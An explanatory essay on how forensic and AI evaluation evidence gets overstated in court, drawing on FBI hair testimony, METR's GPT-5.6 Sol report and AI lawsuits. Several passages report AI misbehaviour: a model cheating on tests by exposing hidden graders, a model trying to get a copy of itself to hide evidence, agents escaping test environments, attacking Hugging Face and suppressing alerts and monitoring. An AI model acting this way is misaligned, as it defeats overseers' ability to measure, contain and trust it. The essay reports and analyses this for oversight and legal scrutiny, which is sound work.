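The FBI had an incentive to find fewer errors in its own work, so its admission that overstatement was routine is credible. But the 96% figure is easy to misread, and some press coverage treated it as proof that the whole field was fake.

The figure covers what examiners said in testimony, not whether their matches were correct. An examiner could exaggerate a correct match, and the defendant could be guilty. In a separate 2002 study, the FBI used DNA to re-examine hairs that its scientists had matched under the microscope and found that 11% came from different people. Most of those matches were therefore correct, but an examiner who implied certainty badly overstated the strength of the evidence.

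It also counts trials rather than individual statements. If an examiner makes 30 statements about the hair during a trial and has a 10% chance of overstating each one, the chance of at least one overstatement is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A reviewer of AI reports should count sentences as well as documents, because a long report has more chances to contain a bad sentence than a short one, even if the long report was written more carefully.

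The review does not establish why examiners exaggerated. About half of the 1,729 written laboratory reports contained errors, compared with 93% of the transcripts. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is the desire to win at trial. They also suggest two other explanations, that testimony is longer than a report and that people choose their words more carefully in writing. The FBI reviewed reports mostly in cases where it had no transcript, so the two figures largely describe different cases and cannot show how much the same examiner's language changed in court.

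Outsiders cannot check the FBI's judgements either, because the FBI has never published the transcripts, case names or full rules for classifying statements. The 93% may also not apply elsewhere. When Cole and colleagues applied the same categories to state and local experts in cases that ended in exoneration, they found erroneous testimony in 39%. They lacked complete transcripts for most cases, so they may have missed some errors.

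More troublingly, they found that cautious phrases such as "consistent with", which passed their review, appeared more often in these exoneration cases than outright errors. At Steven Avery's trial for rape in 1985, an analyst said that a hair was "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that this meant only that a match was "not impossible", and the jury convicted Avery, who was innocent. Such cases show that an expert can stay within the approved wording and still help to convict the wrong person, though they don't prove that the phrase misled jurors, because other evidence also contributed to the verdicts.

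### Certainty without error rates

Hair comparison was one example of a wider problem. In 2009, the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies, concluded that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation" or measured error rates. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by a group of scientists and engineers called the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), described examiners who had testified that they were "100 percent certain" or that their error rate was "essentially zero", although no laboratory test has an error rate of zero.

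PCAST wanted researchers to test many examiners on samples whose true source the researchers knew, and count the wrong answers. Experience, professional judgement and agreement among colleagues could not replace this measurement. In the few studies of bitemark comparison, examiners typically made false matches more than 10% of the time. Fingerprint comparison did better, but Temple Law's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* quotes a passage describing its false positive rate as "likely to be higher than expected by many jurors".

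Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objected to PCAST's figures. He argued that error rates should be lower in practice because colleagues at accredited laboratories check each other's work, which the studies PCAST relied on did not allow. He also argued that the studies measured the particular examiners who took part, not the method. These are good reasons to test the whole procedure, including the checks, but they do not establish its error rate. An AI evaluator with a second reader for every transcript should likewise measure how often the two readers together make a mistake.

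In background material for its proposed wording on hair evidence, the Department of Justice accepted that examiners must not claim to identify one person, attach statistics or imply zero error. But it still called the method valid and reliable. It argued that associating a hair with the wrong person was not necessarily an error, because the method was only meant to include someone in an unknown pool of possible sources. By that definition, an examiner could repeatedly implicate innocent people without making an error. After someone else had found a dangerous capability with better prompts, an AI evaluator could use the same defence by saying that the original test "correctly" found none with the prompts it used.

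### How an AI finding can exceed its evidence

AI evaluation reports seem to have had no equivalent of the FBI's review. NPR quotes Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, as calling transparency in the field "quite poor overall", which would make a review difficult. But the reports that exist show several ways to overstate a result, and each can exaggerate danger as easily as safety. The results in this table are invented:

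| Result | Exaggerates safety | Exaggerates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped 98 of 100 attacks typed into a chat window | They stop 98% of attacks | One user in 50 can get attack code |
| No failures in 100 runs | The model does not fail | It will fail 300 times in 10,000 uses |
| The model solved 2 of 20 hacking tasks with basic tools | It cannot carry out a serious attack | With better tools it would solve them all |
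| The model deleted a record of its own mistake | This was a harmless glitch | It was plotting against its developer |
| The model wrote "this may be a test", then followed the rules | It follows the rules in ordinary use | It breaks them when nobody is watching |

A result from testing a model in a chat window may not apply to other ways of using the same model. When the AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's coding tool to build a custom harness. According to OpenAI, this harness inserted the bypass into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about simple prompts. The reverse mistake is to give testers far more time and computing power than a real attacker would have, and then present the result as the risk to the public. Results are also harder to extend to more complicated systems.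 Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that moving from a single model to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation.

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. On long cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as the record grows. An evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model. Refusals can also hide capability. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 hacking tasks and solves 50 of the other 100. Its success rate is 5% of all tasks or 50% of those it attempted. The 5% describes the version tested, while the 50% is a better guide to what the model could do without its safeguards, although the tasks it refused may have been harder. PCAST makes the same point about forensic tests, saying that an expert should not report a 1% error rate if 990 of 1,000 comparisons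 are inconclusive and the other ten are all false matches.

A low score may matter even if it is accurate. If an attack works once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can recognise success will pay about $2,000 per success on average. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost. Scores can also be too high, for example when the answers were in the model's training data. An expert who treats such a score as evidence of a dangerous capability overstates the threat.

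Claims about motive need the most care, because evaluators see what a model does and have to infer why, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines "cheating" as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. This definition covers only conduct, but a juror who hears the word may imagine a model that knew it was doing wrong. METR thinks cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which is alarming but does not establish a lasting goal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for any long-term purpose. That is also an inference about motive, and it applies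 only to current models.

GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested when Apollo Research examined it, so its correct answers there are weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching them. Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is, if it behaves more recklessly toward a victim it thinks is fictional than it would toward a real one.

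METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are reasonable, so the amount of visible misbehaviour is not enough to establish whether a model has worse tendencies that have gone undetected. METR adds that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

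### What no failures in 100 runs means

Suppose an evaluator attacks a system's safeguards 100 times and never gets through. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or about 300 failures in 10,000 similar uses.

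The 300 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. A claimant's lawyer who tells the jury to expect 300 failures misuses the calculation as badly as a developer who promises none. PCAST notes that four accepted statistical methods put the upper limit on the rate between 1.9% and 3.2% after 100 clean tests. After only 25 clean tests, the true rate could be as high as one in nine. An evaluator would need about 30,000 clean tests to support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000.

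Those limits hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote ten attacks and ran each ten times. If a given attack always gets the same result, the other 90 runs add no information, and ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. If repeated runs agree only some of the time (a correlation of 0.5), the 100 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the limit is about 15%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the report gives only the total of 100 runs.

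The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose all 100 tests were short conversations, but 10% of real conversations are long, and the safeguards fail in half of those. The overall failure rate would be at least 5%, or 500 failures in 10,000 conversations. More short tests would only make the estimate for short conversations more precise. Attackers make this worse by choosing the conditions in which the safeguards are most likely to fail.

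The limit also depends on the marking. If an automated marker detects only half of the failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6% even when the marker finds none. An expert who quotes the 3% limit should therefore be able to say how many different attacks the evaluator used, how the evaluator chose them and how well the marker performed on answers whose correct mark was already known.

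### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not a measure of how long the model can run without stopping.

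In METR's usual test harness, the model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR scored these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
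|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without it. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The remaining tasks could establish so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

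METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An expert who cites the conclusion should disclose that some of the evidence came from the developer.

METR did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. A lawyer who said that METR had confirmed OpenAI's classification would therefore be overstating METR's report.

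OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that were based on non-public material. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

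### Three sentences for a court

Suppose an expert has to describe METR's figures in a report for a judge. An overstated version might read:

> Independent testing has established that GPT-5.6 Sol can work on its own for more than 270 hours.

This sentence uses the figure that counts cheating as success, and it confuses how long a task takes people with how long the model runs. "Established" is the wrong word for a number that METR itself does not trust. The developer's expert could exaggerate in the other direction by writing that tests had shown the model could not complete tasks longer than 11.3 hours. Even if that estimate were exact, the model would succeed half the time at that length and would sometimes complete longer tasks.

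A cautious expert might write something too vague to use:

> METR's results are consistent with a range of capabilities on long software tasks.

Nobody could prove this sentence wrong, because it would still be true if METR's figures were ten times higher or lower. It gives no number, so each side's lawyer could supply one in a closing speech. Something similar happened in the Central Park jogger case in New York, in which several teenagers were wrongfully convicted. A hair expert testified that hairs found on one defendant "could have" come from the victim, but the prosecutor told the jury that a hair "matched".

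An accurate version is longer:

METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of software tasks that take people about 11 hours if attempts that exploit flaws in the test count as failures. The estimate rises to 71 hours if those attempts are excluded and to more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

The warning is in the same sentence as the numbers, so a lawyer who quotes only the numbers has visibly cut the sentence short. The expert should state the confidence intervals and OpenAI's right of approval immediately afterwards.

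### Would better wording help?

One remedy is to have every expert use a fixed scale of phrases, so that "strong support" always means the same thing. A scale makes it easier to catch an expert who departs from it, and the FBI's experience shows what can happen without one. But it doesn't ensure that readers understand the phrases. Garrett and Mitchell (2013) had members of the public judge a case with fingerprint evidence, which the examiner described in either simple or highly confident terms. The wording made little difference to participants' views on guilt, but they gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible.

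Weak phrases can have the opposite of their intended effect. Martire and colleagues (2013) gave students and online volunteers a summary of a theft trial. Some who read expert evidence that weakly supported guilt became less inclined to think the defendant guilty, especially when the expert described the strength of the evidence in words. A judge who reads that tests gave "limited support" for the conclusion that an AI system has a dangerous capability might similarly take this as evidence of safety.

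Putting numbers next to the words seems to help. Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested the scale used in reports on climate change, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Readers tended to give the phrases less extreme meanings than the scale's definitions, and their opinions on climate change influenced their interpretations. They came closer to the definitions when the sentence also gave the numerical range. None of these experiments used AI evidence, and the participants had no lawyers to explain the evidence to them. But the results suggest that evaluators should write "rarely (3 of 300 attempts)" instead of "rarely" alone.

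A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of evidence as a single number. It divides the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, which sounds nearly conclusive. But if only one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds against danger start at 999 to 1, and the probability that a flagged answer is dangerous is

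90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

An expert who reported only the 90 would encourage the court to overestimate the danger. Likelihood ratios suit monitors and automated markers, because evaluators can test these on thousands of answers. They are much less useful for questions such as whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, because the answer is known for too few models to calculate either probability. An expert who guessed the ratio would repeat the mistake of the hair examiners who made up statistics.

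Stated error rates are less elegant than a scale of confident phrases, but easier to check. An evaluator can report how often its marker disagrees with specialists, or how many planted weaknesses its team missed. The experiment with fingerprint evidence also suggests that readers respond to an admission of possible error, which a scale of confident phrases would not give them. If nobody has measured the error rate, the evaluator should say so, because many readers will otherwise assume that somebody has. *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* lists as a common false belief the idea that scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in American courts.

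Fixing the method in advance, as the AI Security Institute does, has limits too. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which produced a main figure of 11.3 hours regardless of which result anyone preferred. But the rule did not make that figure reliable, and reporting only that figure would have left out the most important finding. Courts should therefore ask for the planned analysis first, then for any reasonable alternative that changes the result.

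The last remedy is to require evaluators to list what they did not test. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The list would have to be selective, because no evaluator can test everything and a developer's lawyer could hide one serious gap among 50 trivial ones. The evaluator could name the five gaps most likely to change the report's conclusion and say whether filling each one would probably make the system look safer or more dangerous. For METR's report, the list would include the model's alignment, which was not the focus of the testing, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that had learned to hide.

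Such a list would also help a judge apply Rule 702, which requires the conclusion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method. If long conversations appear on the list, the judge can easily see that the expert has no basis for an opinion about them. The list would do less to control the lawyers, who are free to paraphrase. In England, opposing experts could agree on the exact wording of the main finding in their joint statement, and the judge could then compare each side's closing speech with it.

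## AI experts in court

Courts have had few chances to hear experts on frontier AI. So far, judges have mostly decided preliminary points, such as what an expert may testify about, whether anyone checked a chatbot's references, and what the other side must let an expert inspect. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is likely to need experts on what OpenAI's models did and whether the company should have prevented it.

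### Stuart Russell in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued it, alleging that it had betrayed that purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, his lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) describes him as Musk's only expert on AI technology. Musk's side hired him at $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

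Russell's written report included catastrophic scenarios. On 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep these out of his testimony. She barred him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" but let him describe risks she had found credible, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

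Musk's lawyer Steve Molo objected that experts around the world take these risks seriously, and that OpenAI presents itself as trying to prevent them. He had a point, because if the founders promised to put safety before profit, jurors who don't know what the founders feared may not see why the promise mattered.

But the jurors only needed to know that the founders feared a catastrophe, not whether the fear was justified. The founders' emails and testimony could prove the fear without an expert. An expert opinion that the danger was real might have led jurors to punish OpenAI for endangering humanity, which was not what Musk had sued over. It would also have started an argument about xAI, the AI company Musk launched in 2023. The judge had already remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. Her limit seems right for this case, although a judge hearing a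 claim about unsafe testing would have much less reason to impose it.

The limit was hard to enforce. When a lawyer asked Musk to define artificial general intelligence, he told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year and that he had "extreme concerns" about it. The jury heard these alarming predictions from the plaintiff, although the judge restricted what a specialist could say about the same subject.

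Russell testified on 4 May. He listed dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. He saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". But Musk's lawyers had not asked him to review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its safety policies, so he could not say whether OpenAI had compromised safety in pursuing AGI.

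Later in May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The issue was when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of, and nothing Russell said about AI was relevant to that question.

The size of Russell's fee probably did not affect his opinion. He had signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and long argued for tighter oversight, so the lawyers could predict what he would say before they hired him. Their instructions limited his usefulness more than his pay did. They could have asked him whether OpenAI's safety work had weakened as the company became more commercial, and given him the budgets, test records and release decisions he needed to answer.

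### Experts who relied on AI output

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a maker of satirical videos and a state legislator asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. The state's attorney general submitted a declaration (a written statement signed under penalty of perjury) from Stanford professor Jeff Hancock about the danger deepfakes pose to elections. Hancock reportedly charged the state $600 an hour.

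Hancock cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had apparently invented citations where his notes said to add one. He stood by his conclusions and offered a corrected declaration. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused the correction and excluded the whole declaration. She reasoned that swearing to a document with fake sources had destroyed his credibility with the court, even if the mistake was innocent and the conclusions were sound. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result.

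The judge kept the declaration of the state's other expert and refused to block the law, for reasons that did not depend on Hancock's declaration.

The AI mistake in *Concord v. Anthropic* was smaller. Music publishers accuse Anthropic, which develops Claude, of using song lyrics without permission. The two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations they should sample to find out how often users get lyrics from it. In April 2025, Anthropic submitted a declaration on this question from Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists.

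The sample has to be large because such conversations are rare. If a share *p* of conversations contains lyrics, and the parties want an estimate within a fraction *r* of the true rate with 95% confidence, they need roughly

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*r*² × *p*)

conversations. If one in 10,000 contains lyrics, an estimate within 25% of the true rate takes about 615,000 conversations, and an estimate within 10% takes about 3.8 million. The margin the expert chooses therefore decides how much data the developer has to hand over.

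Chen's declaration cited a statistics article to support its choice of margin. The article was real and the link worked, but the citation gave the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers took the blame, explaining that one of them had used Claude to format the citation and that their checks had missed the errors. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and said the mistake made the rest of the declaration less credible.

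The different penalties make sense because a reader checking the references could have found the article Chen meant to cite, but nothing to support the statements Hancock attributed to invented sources. Both judges treated a bad reference as a sign of how carefully the witness and the lawyers had worked, and neither had to decide whether the expert's opinions were correct.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over the management of a family trust, the damages expert for the side accusing the trustee had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his figures. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021, and got answers of about $948,000, $949,000 and $951,000. The answers differed by only 0.3%, but a calculation like this should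 give the same result every time. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can first decide whether it is reliable.

*Weber* is the closest of the three to an AI evaluation that uses an automated marker. An evaluator who expects to testify should save the marking prompt and the marking model's exact version and settings, and run the marker on some answers several times to see how often the result changes.

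### What an employee can tell the court

An employee like Chen can often explain things no outsider knows, such as which conversations the company stores, how long it keeps them and what each field in the database means. A judge needs this information before ordering the company to produce anything.

An employee's opinions deserve more caution because of the employee's ties to the company. The company can also present the employee's account in a declaration, and the employee then faces no questions unless the other side arranges questioning under oath.

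Under Federal Rule of Evidence 701, a witness who is not testifying as an expert may describe facts and give everyday opinions, but not opinions based on specialised knowledge. An employee can therefore testify that the company stores every prompt for 30 days, because that is a fact. Saying that a million conversations are enough is an expert opinion, and the company must show that it is reliable. An outsider given the same data could check whether a million conversations are enough, but would usually have to take the employee's word about prompt storage.

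### Inspecting the code in *State v. Pickett*

Outside experts cannot check much if the developer won't give them access to the system. A similar dispute arose in the New Jersey case *State v. Pickett* (2021), though over a simpler program than a language model. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder, based partly on evidence from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Their expert, Mark Perlin, had co-founded the company that sells it. The defence wanted its own experts to examine the source code before the judge decided whether the program was reliable.

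The company offered to let the experts inspect the code on strict terms. They could read it under supervision and take only handwritten notes, and they would be liable for $1 million if they leaked it. The code was about 170,000 lines long. Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and argued that an inspection would therefore be pointless. The defence saw the same estimate as a reason to let experts search and test the code with software.

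The trial judge sided with the prosecution, but the appeal court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order. It told judges to consider:

- whether the defence has a good reason for the inspection, supported by expert evidence;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the court can protect the company's trade secrets in some other way than refusing access;
- any other circumstances particular to the case.

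Published studies showed that the program worked, but many were by people connected with the company, and the court was not satisfied with them. It noted that outsiders had found faults in other DNA programs after examining their code.

*Pickett* binds only courts in New Jersey, and a defendant facing prison has a stronger claim to see the evidence than a company suing for money. Its reasoning also needs some adapting for frontier AI. An expert who reads the code that runs a language model learns little about what the model will do, because most of its behaviour comes from its weights. The equivalent of inspecting TrueAllele's code would be being allowed to run the model many times and to inspect the code for its harness and monitoring.

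### Training data and chat logs in the copyright cases

Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI for training its models on their work, and their experts have had to examine the evidence largely on OpenAI's terms. In the authors' case in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 that inspectors would view the training data in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. The inspectors could not bring in phones or copy the data.

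The New York Times searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the results of its searches from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the Times could not use it to trace where its articles had been used. The Times did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the Times had requested. An expert who works on a developer's computers should ask in advance for a backup that neither side can alter alone.

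The news organisations later asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which a computer scientist it had consulted considered enough. After the two sides settled on 20 million, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that seemed relevant, saying this would protect users' privacy. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

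Of the two proposals, only the random sample lets an expert estimate how often ChatGPT conversations reproduce news articles. If one in 100,000 does so, a sample of 20 million will contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. Conversations chosen by keyword give the expert some examples but no rate, and they leave out articles that the model paraphrased without using the keywords. The random sample also includes conversations without any copying, which OpenAI can use to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for other purposes.

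### How protective orders decide who may serve

A protective order lets one side's experts see the other side's confidential material but limits what they may do with it. It usually sorts documents into levels of confidentiality, with the strictest rules for source code. The parties often negotiate the terms and ask the judge to approve them.

The terms of a protective order can disqualify an expert whom the evidence rules would accept. Under the model order for highly sensitive material published by the federal court for northern California, an expert cannot be a past or current employee of a party or of a party's competitor, or expect to become one. Before showing such material to an expert, a party must tell the other side who the expert is, where they work and who has recently paid them for work in their field. The other side may object, but must then show that the risk of harm outweighs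 the need for that expert to see the material.

These restrictions exclude more people in frontier AI than in most industries because so many AI specialists have worked for a developer. A former Google safety engineer would be well qualified to judge OpenAI's precautions, but the model order would keep the engineer from seeing the most sensitive records unless the parties or the judge changed its wording. An outside evaluator that tests models for Google under contract is not an employee, so the definition might allow it. OpenAI could still object that what the evaluator learned would help a rival.

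Some orders also restrict an expert's later work, for instance by barring people who have seen a company's technical secrets from helping its competitors with similar technology. A university professor may not mind losing that work, but a professional evaluator could lose more in contracts than it earned from the case. The strictest orders may therefore leave a court with academics who have never worked inside a developer.

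Protective orders have the unexpected benefit of limiting expert shopping, but only by the developer's opponent. Under terms like the model order's, a party that wants to show the other side's secrets to a consultant has to name that consultant, even if it does not plan to call them as a witness. The developer can therefore count the experts its opponent has consulted on the developer's confidential material, but it does not have to name the experts who examine its own secrets. A judge could fix this imbalance by requiring both sides to name everyone who has tested the model for the case.

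An expert may also discover something dangerous while bound by the order. If a plaintiff's expert found a new way for agents to escape a test environment, the order might prevent the expert from warning other developers. The parties should agree in advance on an official whom the expert may tell.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"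 and says that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. The state has not yet had to prove these allegations.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunctions would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

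The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents and two named defendants would produce a penalty of only $400,000. But the state also alleges misleading statements, which may have reached millions of people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of medical implants. An expert's estimate of how many people OpenAI's statements reached could therefore affect the penalty far more than a count of escapes.

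### The missing records and OpenAI's reply

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. IBTimes UK also notes that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

The state knows little about the rest. At the end of September, it served an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several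 times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the records. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before the public sees that account. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Those records should include an unchanged copy of each model involved, because an expert can learn from logs what the agents did but not how often they would do it again.

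OpenAI also argues that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement reported in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company cites the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The outside investigators included staff from METR and Redwood Research.

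Those reports may be harder to use in court than in a press statement. If OpenAI offers one to prove what happened, the state can object that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone the other side cannot question. Since *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert witness in California also may not repeat disputed facts from such a report as if they were true. OpenAI would probably have to call the investigators, and the state could then ask them what they had been unable to examine. The state can use OpenAI's own publications more easily, because the hearsay rule does not stop a party from using its opponent's statements. For example, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

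### What experts will have to answer

A judge will probably decide most or all of the case without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the government seeks penalties. The judge may therefore want a court-appointed expert, particularly to help draft an injunction that engineers can carry out. These are the likely technical questions:

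| Question for the expert | Evidence needed | Left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents escape? | Logs, the settings of the test environment, copies of the models | Whether OpenAI is legally responsible |
| Could OpenAI have foreseen it? | Warnings, staff messages and test results from before the attack | How clear a warning has to be before a company must act |
| Did other developers take better precautions? | Their confidential safety practices | Whether the usual precautions were good enough |
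| How often did OpenAI lose control? | A full list of incidents, a definition of "loss of control" and the total number of test runs | How many violations of the law there were |
| Would the proposed safeguards work? | Tests of the whole system, including the staff who respond to alarms | Whether the benefit justifies the cost |

Hindsight is most likely to distort an expert's judgment about foreseeability. An expert who already knows that agents attacked Hugging Face will find the early warnings obvious. The court could reduce this bias by giving the expert OpenAI's records in date order, mixed with records of test runs that ended harmlessly, and asking for a written estimate of the danger at each stage. The expert would still know about the attack, but not which of the lesser-known runs went wrong.

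To compare OpenAI with its competitors, an expert would need information that those companies guard closely. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain them through prompts (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI may therefore be able to show that it did much the same as many of its competitors, but that would not necessarily excuse it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied them at the time.

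The count of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many tests were run. An agent that fetched a harmless web page without permission and one that stole passwords might both count as having escaped control. Eighty incidents in 1,000 test runs would suggest that containment was unreliable, while 80 in ten million would suggest that it rarely failed. Even the lower rate could be unacceptable if one failure could shut down a hospital. An expert can report the rate and describe how serious each incident was, but the court should decide how much risk the public should bear.

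An incident on 20 September shows why an expert should test the proposed safeguards as a whole. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The system would have passed a test that measured only how quickly the monitor raised an alarm, and it might also have satisfied an injunction that required only "effective monitoring".

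The logs may be incomplete. The state points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An expert would need to compare the agents' logs with records the agents could not have changed, such as those kept by Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

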